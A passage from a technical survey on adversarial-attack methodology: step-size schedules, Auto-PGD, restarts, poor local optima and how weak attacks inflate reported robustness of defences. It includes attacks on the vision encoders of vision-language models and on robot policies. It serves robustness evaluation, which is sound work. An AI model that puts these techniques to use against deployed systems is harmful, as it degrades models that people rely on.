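The scale of the sum matters because the value of 1 is fixed. The published algorithm divides each gradient by its L1 norm, so after ten steps the absolute entries of the sum add up to at most 10. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels spreads that total over 150,528 values. The divisor would stay at 1 for nearly every pixel, and the image would hardly change. Since the attack fools its source model every time, the code probably divides by the mean absolute entry instead, as the NI-FGSM code seems to do.

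The accompanying theorem sets αₜ = γ/√t, where γ is a positive constant. It shows that the gap between the highest loss within the budget and the loss at the average of all the images visited shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. An attack normally returns the last image rather than this average.

The theorem also assumes that J is concave over the allowed images. Tao and colleagues argue that this is mild because the budget keeps the attack close to the original image. A small budget makes the loss closer to linear but doesn't make it concave, so the objection to Long and colleagues' theorem applies here too.

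The bound grows with the number of pixel values, so it would be uninformative for a short attack even if J were concave. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ε = 16/255 and ten steps, it is more than 200 times the largest gap possible under concavity and the bounded gradient alone.

The experiments used a constant α = γε/T instead of the theorem's schedule, with γ chosen by grid search between 2 and 4. Compared with MI-FGSM, the new attack raised transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, and to VGG-16, an older network, from 59.4% to 67.2%. Transfer to two vision transformers rose by less than one percentage point. Standard MI-FGSM uses γ = 1, so the new attack's step parameter was two to four times larger. In a separate sweep, the new attack's success rose with γ up to about 2 and then levelled off, so longer steps may explain some of the gain. Running MI-FGSM with the same α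 and clipping would have shown whether they do.

White-box attacks on the image classifiers already succeeded close to 100% of the time, but attacks on the vision encoders of two open vision-language models had more room for improvement. The table shows accuracy on questions about text in images, with and without text extracted from the image added to the prompt.

| Model and prompt | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | Decaying steps |
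|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text | 58.5% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| PrismVLM, with extracted text | 61.9% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 27.0% |

Decaying steps lowered accuracy by up to 4.6 points more than MI-FGSM did. This is better evidence about measured robustness than the transfer results, although it has the same uncertainty about step length.

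*Adapting Step-size* had already used a different form of decay, based on AdaGrad's accumulated squared gradients. If a pixel's gradient is 0.004, then 0.002, then 0.001, the sign step moves the pixel by α each time. If we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero, the AdaGrad steps shrink as the gradient fades, from α to 0.45α to 0.22α. In transfer tests, the AdaGrad attack consistently beat the basic iterative method, but its momentum version was only competitive with MI-FGSM.

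A simpler schedule multiplies the step size α by a constant below 1 after every step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this schedule in *Attention Hijacking* for a targeted white-box attack on vision-language models, after finding that with a fixed step size the attack alternated between success and failure late in the run. Without the decay, the success rate on the original question fell from 100% to 90.0%.

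### Auto-PGD

All these schedules either shorten the steps regardless of the attack's progress or adjust them using only gradients. Auto-PGD instead checks whether the loss is rising. *Reliable evaluation*, which introduced Auto-PGD, argues that ordinary PGD does not take this into account and that its loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a large number of steps does not show that an attack is strong.

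Given a budget of N steps, Auto-PGD works like this against an L-infinity limit:

1. Set α = 2ε, take one ordinary sign step and project it.
2. At each later step, compute z, the point that a projected sign step of size α would reach from the current image xₖ.
3. Move to xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)), where P is the projection.
4. Keep the image with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve α. After a halving, continue from the image with the highest loss.

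The last term in line 3 is the momentum, which adds a quarter of the previous movement. Because it doesn't sum gradients, it needs no rule for normalising them. It also keeps the early steps from landing only on corners. Suppose ε = 8 and a pixel moves from 0 to 8 in the first step, then its gradient changes sign. A plain step of 2ε would take it to −8. In Auto-PGD, z is also −8, but the pixel moves to 8 − 12 + 2 = −2.

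The checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on. The first comes after 22% of the steps. The next interval is 19%, and each one after that is 3 points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves α at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
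- α stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss hasn't improved since then.

The rule about the highest loss catches cycles that the 75% rule would miss. If the loss repeats the pattern 1, 2, 3, 4, three out of every four steps raise it, but the loss never exceeds 4.

If α halves at every checkpoint of a 100-step run, it falls from 2ε to ε/64 for the last few steps, or from 16 brightness levels to 0.125 when ε = 8. The attack uses the long early steps to search widely for a promising region and the short later ones to increase the loss there. Returning to the best image matters because the attack may be far from it at a checkpoint.

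*Reliable evaluation* first compared Auto-PGD with PGD that used the same momentum term and one of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. It tested four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, on 1,000 images each. The fixed-step attacks ran for 1,000 iterations, while Auto-PGD ran separately with budgets of between 25 and 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than the fixed-step attacks at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly but ended higher, because it spent longer on the wide search.

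The larger comparison ran Auto-PGD and six fixed-step attacks on 43 models, with the same number of steps for every attack. The fixed-step attacks used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The table shows how often Auto-PGD beat the best of the six. It also shows the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under PGD with momentum and α = ε/4, the fixed-step attack that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

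| Loss | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six | Average accuracy, fixed ε/4 | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The count of wins is a demanding test because it uses the best fixed-step attack for each model, chosen after seeing the results. The averages show a smaller advantage, of one to two points over a single sensible step size. Using ε/4 with momentum throughout would have given fairly accurate robustness estimates for most of these models.

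Auto-PGD did worse than a fixed step mainly on defences with masked gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. If following the gradients doesn't reliably increase the loss, few steps raise it, so Auto-PGD probably keeps halving α and ends up searching only a small region. A fixed step of 2ε keeps jumping between distant corners of the ε-ball, a crude random search that may find a misclassified image by chance.

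### Sweeps on image detectors and robot policies

Two recent sweeps show how much a poorly chosen fixed step can weaken an attack. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of AI-generated images. They ran untargeted PGD on six detectors at once and tested the resulting images on a seventh, holding out each of the seven in turn.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An attack's success rate is the percentage by which this area falls, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts as 50%. The table gives their averages after ten steps, and each cell also shows the step size as a multiple of ε.

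| Budget ε | α = 0.01 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 64.8% (0.32ε) | 57.6% (0.96ε) | 40.1% (1.59ε) |
| 16/255 | 69.8% (0.16ε) | 78.7% (0.48ε) | 73.2% (0.80ε) |
| 32/255 | – | 86.8% (0.24ε) | 87.5% (0.40ε) |

The best step size varies with the budget ε but always lies between about 0.3ε and 0.5ε. At ε = 16/255, the smallest steps cover only 1.6ε in total, too little for a pixel that starts at one limit to reach the other. At ε = 8/255, a single step of the largest size crosses most of the allowed range. Changing α from 0.01 to 0.05 at that budget lowered attack success by 24.7 points, whereas tripling the number of steps changed the success of the chosen settings by at most 4.6 points.

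These are transfer results, so they don't measure how much each step size raised the loss on the six attacked detectors. They are consistent with the experiment with ResNet-50 and Inception v3, in which two steps of ε/2 transferred better than twenty steps of ε/20.

In the other sweep, the published step size was too small. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, studied robot policies that choose arm movements from camera images, and an attack on them that places an optimised patch in the scene. Every version of the attack ran for 11 passes through the data with the same random seed and batch size. Lower task success means a stronger attack, and each figure comes from 200 trials.

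| Update | Step size | Task success, "can" | Task success, "square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient (the released patch) | – | 0.175 | 0.680 |
| Sign step, with the published settings | 0.0001 | 0.185 | 0.700 |
| Sign step | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

Raising only the step size cut task success by 16 points on one task and 22.5 on the other, far more than chance would explain. Even a step of 0.0005 reduced success on the can task to 0.030. The useful range therefore spans at least a factor of ten, and the published value was a factor of five below it. If the patch's pixel values run from 0 to 1, crossing the full range takes 10,000 steps of 0.0001 but only 200 steps of 0.005.

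The weak attack also made a defence look useful. Fine-tuning the policy's vision encoder on attacked images recovered 44% of the task success lost to the published attack, but only 7.3% of the loss when the attack used a larger step size. Jiang checked the gradients and concluded that the defence wasn't masking them. The encoder had become less sensitive, which made the gradient smaller, but the length of a sign step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient.

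However, an attack with enough steps to cross the perturbation budget may still need more to optimise the perturbation. In a separate attack on individual camera frames, Jiang used ε = 0.03 and α = ε/16. Fifty steps cover just over 3ε, more than the width of the budget, but left task success at 0.780. Task success fell to 0.560 with 200 steps and was 0.640 with 500, so Jiang treated the attack as saturated at 200.

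### What adaptive schedules leave to choose

Adaptive schedules have arguably solved this problem. *Reliable evaluation* describes the number of steps as Auto-PGD's only free variable, which is nearly right for image classifiers with an L-infinity budget. In that setting, an evaluator no longer has to guess α, and on most models Auto-PGD does better than six reasonable guesses.

However, changing the number of steps moves the checkpoints. A 1,000-step run keeps α at 2ε for at least 220 steps, so its first 100 steps differ from those of a 100-step run. To check whether more steps help, an evaluator has to start a new run. The longer run may miss an image that the shorter one broke, so it is safer to count an image as broken if either run succeeds.

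Auto-PGD also has constants, including the starting step of 2ε, the 75% threshold and the spacing of the checkpoints. They worked across many image classifiers but may not suit other attacks. A patch attack often lets pixels inside the patch take any value, so there is no small ε to set the first step. If ε were the full pixel range, the first step would make every colour value in the patch as dark or as bright as possible. Only a sweep of step sizes would show whether that is a good start for an attack on a robot policy.

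The other schedules have more parameters to tune. The decaying-step method still needs a value for γ, Wang and colleagues' method needs an initial step size and a decay rate, and the momentum attack in *Adapting Step-size* has a step size, a momentum factor and a stabilising constant.

The choice of loss is separate from the step-size schedule and often matters more. On the 43 models, replacing a fixed step of ε/4 with Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy under cross-entropy by less than one percentage point, while switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by more than five. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 93.52% clean accuracy, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR.

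The evaluator also chooses whether to target particular wrong classes. Auto-PGD with DLR was stronger with nine target classes tried in turn than with five untargeted runs from random starts on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest difference was 12.48 points, on a model with 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack.

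## Poor local optima and how to recognise them

An attack with a suitable loss and step size can still get stuck at a poor local optimum. There, the model still gives the correct label and no small allowed change to the image raises the loss, although another allowed image would fool the model. The evaluator counts the original image as robust, as after any other failed run. More steps won't help, but a new starting point or a different target class may, so it is useful to know why a run failed.

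### Four explanations for a failed run

When an attack misses an adversarial example that exists within the perturbation budget, the loss, the gradient norm and a second run from a new random start can help explain why.

| Explanation | Loss during the run | Gradient norm | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall: the image hardly moves | Flat from the first step | Tiny or exactly zero | Usually stalls again |
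| Oscillation: the image keeps returning to the same positions | Jumps between the same few values | Doesn't fade | Usually oscillates again |
| Poor local optimum | Rises, then levels off with the label still correct | Near zero, or large while the budget blocks every step | Often ends at a different loss, and may succeed |
| Gradient masking | Flat, erratic or level, depending on the model | Zero, noisy or large | May fail every time, even if a search without gradients succeeds |

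Gradient masking is a property of the model that can cause stalls, oscillations or poor local optima in individual attack runs.

An attack can stall even when the gradient norm is large. If every pixel is at a limit of the perturbation budget and its gradient points outwards, the projection undoes each step and the image stops moving. An evaluator should therefore record how far the image moves after projection, as well as the gradient norm.

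Restarts that find no new adversarial examples are also ambiguous evidence of robustness. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that its defence loses little accuracy when PGD goes from 100 to 1,000 steps, and almost none with several random restarts. It concludes that the model doesn't mask its gradients. That conclusion is too strong, because a model whose gradients round to zero everywhere would also withstand any number of steps and restarts.

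### A penalty that made an attack oscillate

Sometimes the attacker's own objective causes the failure. Carlini and Wagner wanted a targeted attack that finds the smallest perturbation in the L-infinity norm, and they first tried to minimise

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞,

where f measures how far the model is from predicting the target class. The norm depends only on the largest entry of δ, so the penalty pulls that entry down and ignores all the others.

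Suppose two entries are 0.50 and 0.49. At each step the misclassification term pushes both up by 0.01, and the penalty pulls the larger one down by 0.02. The entries become 0.49 and 0.50, then return to 0.50 and 0.49, and keep alternating for the rest of the run. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent quickly got stuck between two suboptimal solutions in this way.

They replaced the norm with a penalty on every entry that exceeds a threshold τ. If τ is 0.45 in the example, the penalty lowers both entries together, to 0.49 and 0.48, then to 0.48 and 0.47. The attack starts with τ = 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 whenever it finds a solution with all entries below τ. With this change, the attack succeeded on every MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image they tried.

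Carlini and Wagner also describe a stall that can occur when a program clips the image inside the loss function to keep pixels in range. The attack can push a pixel's underlying value far above the maximum, where the derivative is zero. Gradient descent then gets no signal to lower the pixel, even when that would help.

### A loss with two peaks

A one-pixel example shows how the starting point can decide the result. Let the pixel's change δ range from −8 to 8, and let the loss be the leading rival's logit minus the true class's, so the model is wrong wherever the loss is positive. The loss follows straight lines between these points:

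| Change δ | −8 | −6 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −2.5 | −1 | −3.5 |

The loss has a peak at 3, where the model is still correct, and a higher one at −6, where it is wrong. An attack that starts at the original image with sign steps of 1 moves to 1, 2 and 3, and its loss rises from −2.5 to −1. It then steps back and forth around that peak. An attack that starts at −3 moves to −4 and −5, where the loss is 1 and the model is wrong.

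To get from δ = 3 to the higher peak, the first attack would have to pass through δ = −1, where the loss is only −3. Momentum might carry an attack across a shallow dip, but here it would have to carry the attack downhill for four units. A smaller step size would only bring the attack closer to δ = 3.

Random restarts are the usual remedy. Any start below −1 leads to the higher peak, and those starts make up 7/16 of the range. The chance that five independent runs all miss it is (9/16)⁵, or about 6%.

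If a share q of starting points leads to an adversarial example, n runs all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001, twenty runs would find an adversarial example only 2% of the time. Twenty failures rule out values of q above about 14% at the 95% confidence level, but give almost no information about smaller values.

Minimum-norm attacks have no fixed budget, so they need a different rule for choosing starting points. Carlini and Wagner suggest random points no further from the original than the closest adversarial example found so far. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* starts at half that distance.

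### Similar losses from many starting points

Mądry and colleagues argued that poor local optima are rarely a serious problem. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the loss levelled off. On both normally and adversarially trained networks, the final losses for a given image were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers.

The runs ended at images about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. The loss seemed to have many separate peaks of similar height, so Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does.

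This is good evidence about where PGD tends to end up on those networks, but weaker evidence about the highest loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. For example, if PGD could reach a higher peak only from starts in which each of 20 particular pixels lies in a specific half of its range, about one random start in a million would qualify, and 100,000 starts would have a 91% chance of missing the peak.

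Attack runs with similar final losses can also end in different predicted labels. If the runs for an image all end close to the decision boundary, some may cross it while others stop just short. Restarts lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST model by almost three percentage points.

Restarts also produced moderate gains in other tests of adversarially trained models. *ME-Net* (2019) attacked the CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues with 100 steps of 4/255, and additional restarts lowered its accuracy from 43.8% to 41.9%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) used 10,000 restarts on an adversarially trained MNIST model. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.0%, so a single run had missed adversarial examples for at least 47 of the 1,000 test images.

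### Logit pairing

The clustering that Mądry and colleagues found doesn't occur in every kind of model. The clearest counterexamples are defences that train a network to keep logits similar or small. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits for an image and those for its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

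*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the released model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

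The figures of 27.9% and 0.6% may not describe the same network, because the defence's developers told Engstrom and colleagues that their own results came from different, unreleased models. The effect of extra steps on the released model doesn't depend on that comparison.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found that the defence sometimes made it lower and bumpier near the original image. The attack needed more steps than on an undefended network but still succeeded, so this looks more like slow progress than a poor local optimum.

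Mosbach and colleagues found that longer runs were not enough for some related models. They first searched for a better step size and number of steps, then added restarts. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images for each dataset. The attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and targeted on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and training method | Default attack | Better settings, one run | Better settings, many runs |
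|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing (fine-tuned) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

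On MNIST, with ε = 76.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, the default was 40 steps of size 2.55 and the better settings were 200 steps of size 50, with 10,000 runs in the last column. On the other two datasets, with ε = 16, the default was 10 steps of size 2 and the better settings were 400 steps of size 4, with 100 runs in the last column.

The default attacks were too short. Forty steps of 2.55 cover 102 brightness levels, but a pixel that starts at one limit of the budget must move 153 to reach the other. Correcting this accounted for most of the drop in logit squeezing's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about half on MNIST, where restarts then lowered accuracy by another 34 percentage points. The single long run must therefore have missed an existing adversarial example on at least 340 of the 1,000 images.

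For clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 attack runs on individual MNIST images. On some images, only a few starting points led to a loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. A loss above that value means the attack has succeeded, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability.

These gains require far more compute. The default attack on MNIST calculates 40 gradients per image, and the strongest one calculates 2 million. An evaluator can't routinely run an attack that long, but its results show that a single failed run is weak evidence that such a model is robust.

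An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients can also leave measured robustness too high. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. One run left 54.1% accuracy on the MNIST model with logit squeezing. That was lower than the 70.6% under default PGD, which is a warning sign, but still far above 5.0%. A bumpy loss obstructs a local search even when the search estimates the gradient instead of calculating it.

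Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need less computation. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for ordinary adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether this small advantage is real robustness or another effect of the distorted loss.

### Imbalanced gradients

A loss can also direct the attack towards a poor local optimum from the first step. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the highest logit among the wrong classes, z_max, and one that lowers the true class's logit, z_y. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when these parts point in different directions and one is much larger than the other.

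Their example has one pixel, two classes and an allowed change from −2 to 2. Suppose the part that raises the rival has a slope of −1 at the start and the part that lowers the true class has a slope of 3. The sum is 2, so the attack moves to +2, where the model is still correct. The rival overtakes the true class only near −2. Normalising the gradient can't fix this because its direction is wrong.

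Ma and colleagues measure the problem with a gradient imbalance ratio:

1. Keep only the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs.
2. Split these pixels according to which part is larger.
3. Add up the absolute values of the combined gradient within each group.
4. Divide the larger total by the smaller.

For three pixels, let the gradient of z_max be (3, −1, 2) and that of −z_y be (−1, 4, 1). The third pixel is excluded because both parts are positive. The combined gradient is 2 on the first pixel, where z_max has the larger gradient, and 3 on the second, where −z_y does, so the ratio is 3/2 = 1.5.

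Four CIFAR-10 defences had much higher ratios than ordinary adversarial training. On all four, a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255 succeeded more often when it only raised the rival class's logit than when it used the full margin loss. This is surprising because the rival's logit is only half of the loss and so contains less information than the whole. On the adversarially trained model, dropping half of the loss weakened the attack, as expected.

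For one image, Ma and colleagues found that the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowers the true class's logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction. The attack could succeed by raising the true class's logit, presumably because another class's logit rose faster.

Their margin decomposition attack uses each term of the margin loss separately before combining them. In the first stage, runs alternate between only raising the rival's logit and only lowering the true class's. Each run then switches to the full margin loss. In the one-pixel example, a run that starts by raising the rival's logit goes straight to −2.

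Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences published since 2018. On 6 of them, accuracy was more than 2% lower under the new attack than under the best single attack they had tried before. They identify label smoothing, which trains a model to give every wrong class a little probability, as one of the main causes. The imbalance ratio can indicate the problem but doesn't predict how much a model's robustness has been overstated, so an evaluator still has to run the attack.

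### Commitment to an unreachable class

With more than two classes, an untargeted attack can also choose the wrong rival. Take one pixel with a change δ between −1 and 1, a true class and two rivals, A and B. Their logits relative to the true class are

A: −1 + 0.8δ, and B: −3 − 4δ.

Class A starts closer to the true class but only reaches −0.2, so the attack can never make the model predict it. Class B starts further away but overtakes the true class once δ falls below −0.75.

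The cross-entropy gradient weights each rival class by its probability. At δ = 0, A is about 7.4 times as probable as B, which outweighs B's steeper slope, so the attack increases δ. By δ = 0.5, A is more than 80 times as probable as B, and B's influence relative to A's shrinks with each step. The attack ends at δ = 1, where the model still predicts the true class. The margin loss fails in the same way because it depends only on the leading rival.

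A multi-targeted attack avoids this by using a different target class in each run. When B is the target, the attack ignores A and moves directly to −1, where B leads by 1. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate version of this procedure. Targeting every wrong class takes 999 runs per image on ImageNet, so evaluators usually target only the few most probable ones.

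Random starts also help in this example. With cross-entropy, any start below about −0.08, or 46% of the range, leads to B. But random noise may hardly change which rival is ahead, especially when the network has learned to ignore noise. Output-diversified initialisation chooses starting points that produce different logits, for example by first taking a few steps that raise a random combination of the logits, so some runs begin with B ahead of A.

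Conjugate-gradient attacks change the direction of each step instead of the starting point. They move along

dₜ = gₜ + βₜdₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is the current gradient and dₜ₋₁ the previous direction. This resembles momentum, except that βₜ depends on how the gradient has just changed. The resulting steps can differ considerably from the plain gradient, which may take the attack out of A's region, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. In the one-pixel example, an attack that starts at 0 with both vectors pointing up would still go the wrong way.

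Comparisons of these methods need to account for the extra runs. When Auto-PGD did better with nine targets than with five untargeted runs, it also used 80% more computation, assuming runs of equal length. Four more random starts could explain the smaller gains, but not the largest, which was more than 12 points.

### High loss with the correct label

Cross-entropy is only a proxy for misclassification, so an attack can fail even at the highest loss within the budget. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of a CIFAR-10 image. The model classifies one correctly at a loss of 1.196 but misclassifies the other at a lower loss of 1.057.

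Poor local optima are common enough to affect results. On one adversarially trained ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack broke 190 images that PGD did not. On those images, PGD's failed attempts had a higher cross-entropy loss than the Carlini–Wagner attack's successful ones, by 0.105 on average. More steps or restarts with the same loss could easily make these failures worse, because PGD had already reached a higher value of the loss it maximises.

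Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization, divides its steps into cycles and each cycle into five stages:

1. Lower the probability of the true class.
2. Raise the leading rival's probability relative to the true class's.
3. Do the same while pushing down the third-largest probability. The next two stages push down the fourth- and fifth-largest.
4. Start the next cycle from the image that the last stage produced.

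While the attack is still failing, the loss from the third stage onwards is approximately

(p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p₍ₙ₎),

where p_r is the leading rival's probability and p₍ₙ₎ is the n-th largest. For the failed image above, whose three largest probabilities are 30.3%, 20.2% and 9.8%, the value is about −0.96. Taking probability away from the third class increases the denominator and so raises the loss, and some of that probability can go to the leading rival. On the 190 images that PGD had missed, the new attack failed on only 20.

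Each attack in the main comparison had 500 steps per image. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, for one adversarially trained ResNet-34 and for the average of four defences with the same architecture.

| Attack | One model | Average of four defences |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Auto-PGD, 10 runs of 50 steps | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Sequential Difference Maximization | 58.8% | 54.3% |

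The average gain is 5.0 points over PGD but only 1.8 over the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss already compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class. Much of the improvement over PGD therefore probably comes from the loss. The comparison changes the loss and the schedule together, so it doesn't show how much the cycles contribute.

Liu and colleagues also say their attack is the strongest at every budget they tried. But in their own figures, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead at large budgets, for example by 92.93% to 92.63% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. They chose the number of cycles, stages and steps through extensive trials, and they acknowledge that new models or datasets may need new values.

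### Disagreement between attacks

Two attacks with the same success rate may fail on different images. On the ResNet-34 in the table, the success rates of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack differ by only 0.3 points, but 1.84% of the images were broken only by PGD and 1.57% only by the Carlini–Wagner attack. Together, the two attacks broke 58.1% of the images in 1,000 steps, while Sequential Difference Maximization broke 58.8% in 500.

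*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change a few pixels to any value. Its attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, repeatedly tries swapping some of the changed pixels for others. The gradient influences which swaps it considers, but it keeps a swap only if the true loss improves.

The paper compares the final version of its attack with an earlier one that chooses pixels differently and spends a quarter of its steps adjusting their values. Across 13 combinations of CIFAR-10 model and budget, each version broke 256 images that the other missed. The two versions therefore measured the same overall robustness before rounding, although they disagreed on 512 of the 21,000 results. Counting an image as broken when either version succeeded would lower pooled accuracy 1.2 points below what each version measured alone.

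In each of the 512 disagreements, one version found an adversarial example, so the other version's search missed one that exists. This doesn't prove that the failed run reached a local optimum. That run could have run out of steps, and both versions make random choices, so two runs of the same version would also disagree on some images.

The paper has better evidence that single runs get stuck. Two 10,000-step runs of the earlier version beat a single 23,000-step run on 9 of the 13 combinations, despite using 13% less computation. If the long run had still been making steady progress, the two shorter runs should have done worse.

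In these tests, accepting every proposed swap left between 9.1 and 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken than refusing every downhill move, although one might expect refusal to trap the attack more easily. Changing a whole pixel is a large jump, so the gradient often predicts its effect badly, and an attack that accepts everything drifts away from good positions. An attack that refuses downhill moves can still jump past some small peaks, because the swaps are random and can involve several pixels at once.

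Shrinking the set of allowed perturbations can also expose missed adversarial examples. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited the total change to an image, then capped the change to each pixel value. Any perturbation that respects the cap was already allowed without it, so an attack that succeeds on more images with the cap must have missed adversarial examples without it.

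In 2 of the 18 main comparisons by Shirian and colleagues, the measured success rate nevertheless rose with the cap. The larger increase was on a vision transformer for ImageNet, where Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without the cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The uncapped attack must have missed an adversarial example on at least 3.75% of the images. Shirian and colleagues attribute the increases to the attacks' limited computation. The capped and uncapped runs also used different projection code, so the cap may not be why the search improved, but the uncapped attack missed those examples either way.

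These comparisons are harder to interpret when the classifier is randomised. Suppose it mislabels an unaltered image 1% of the time. An evaluator who submits that image 100 times and counts any error as a successful attack has a 63% chance of recording one, even though the image was never altered. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* points out this problem and instead estimates the probability of a correct prediction. An evaluator should test each image from a successful run repeatedly before concluding that a restart escaped a poor local optimum.

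## Robustness results that changed when the optimiser changed

An attack that misses adversarial examples makes a model look more robust than it is. If it misses more of them on a new defence than on an older one, the new defence also looks like an improvement. The argument that some published improvements arose this way goes as follows:

1. The threat model fixes a model's true robust accuracy.
2. An attack can only show that this accuracy is no higher than a certain value.
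3. Changing the optimiser can lower that value by as much as new defences claim to gain.
4. A reported gain may therefore come from a weak attack and not from a more robust model.

The first two steps follow from the definitions, as long as the attack stays within the budget. Whether the optimiser matters as much as the argument claims depends on what else changed when researchers re-evaluated actual defences.

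Some errors also cancel. Suppose a new defence has true robust accuracy A, and the attack misses an existing adversarial example on a further share s of the images. Measured accuracy is then A + s. If the corresponding values for an older defence are A₀ and s₀, the reported gain is

(A − A₀) + (s − s₀).

If the attack misses equally many images on both models, the reported gain is correct even though both accuracies are too high. The gain is exaggerated only when the attack misses more images on the defended model than on the baseline.

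### Published defences under a common attack

In 2020, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, using each model's own norm and budget. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 200-step PGD with 180 restarts.

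Some of the original results used only part of the test set, and a few models had to be retrained for the survey, so small differences may have other causes, but falls of 30 points are far too large to explain this way.

The survey covers 25 models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 47.0%, and 16 of the other models had higher reported accuracies, by a median of 9.7 points. Under AutoAttack, 7 of those 16 were less robust than the Mądry model.

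| Training method | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Reported gain | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% | – | – |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.5% | +15.5 | +15.5 |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.6% | +13.6 | −7.4 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% | +21.7 | −7.6 |
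| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% | +11.6 | −14.7 |

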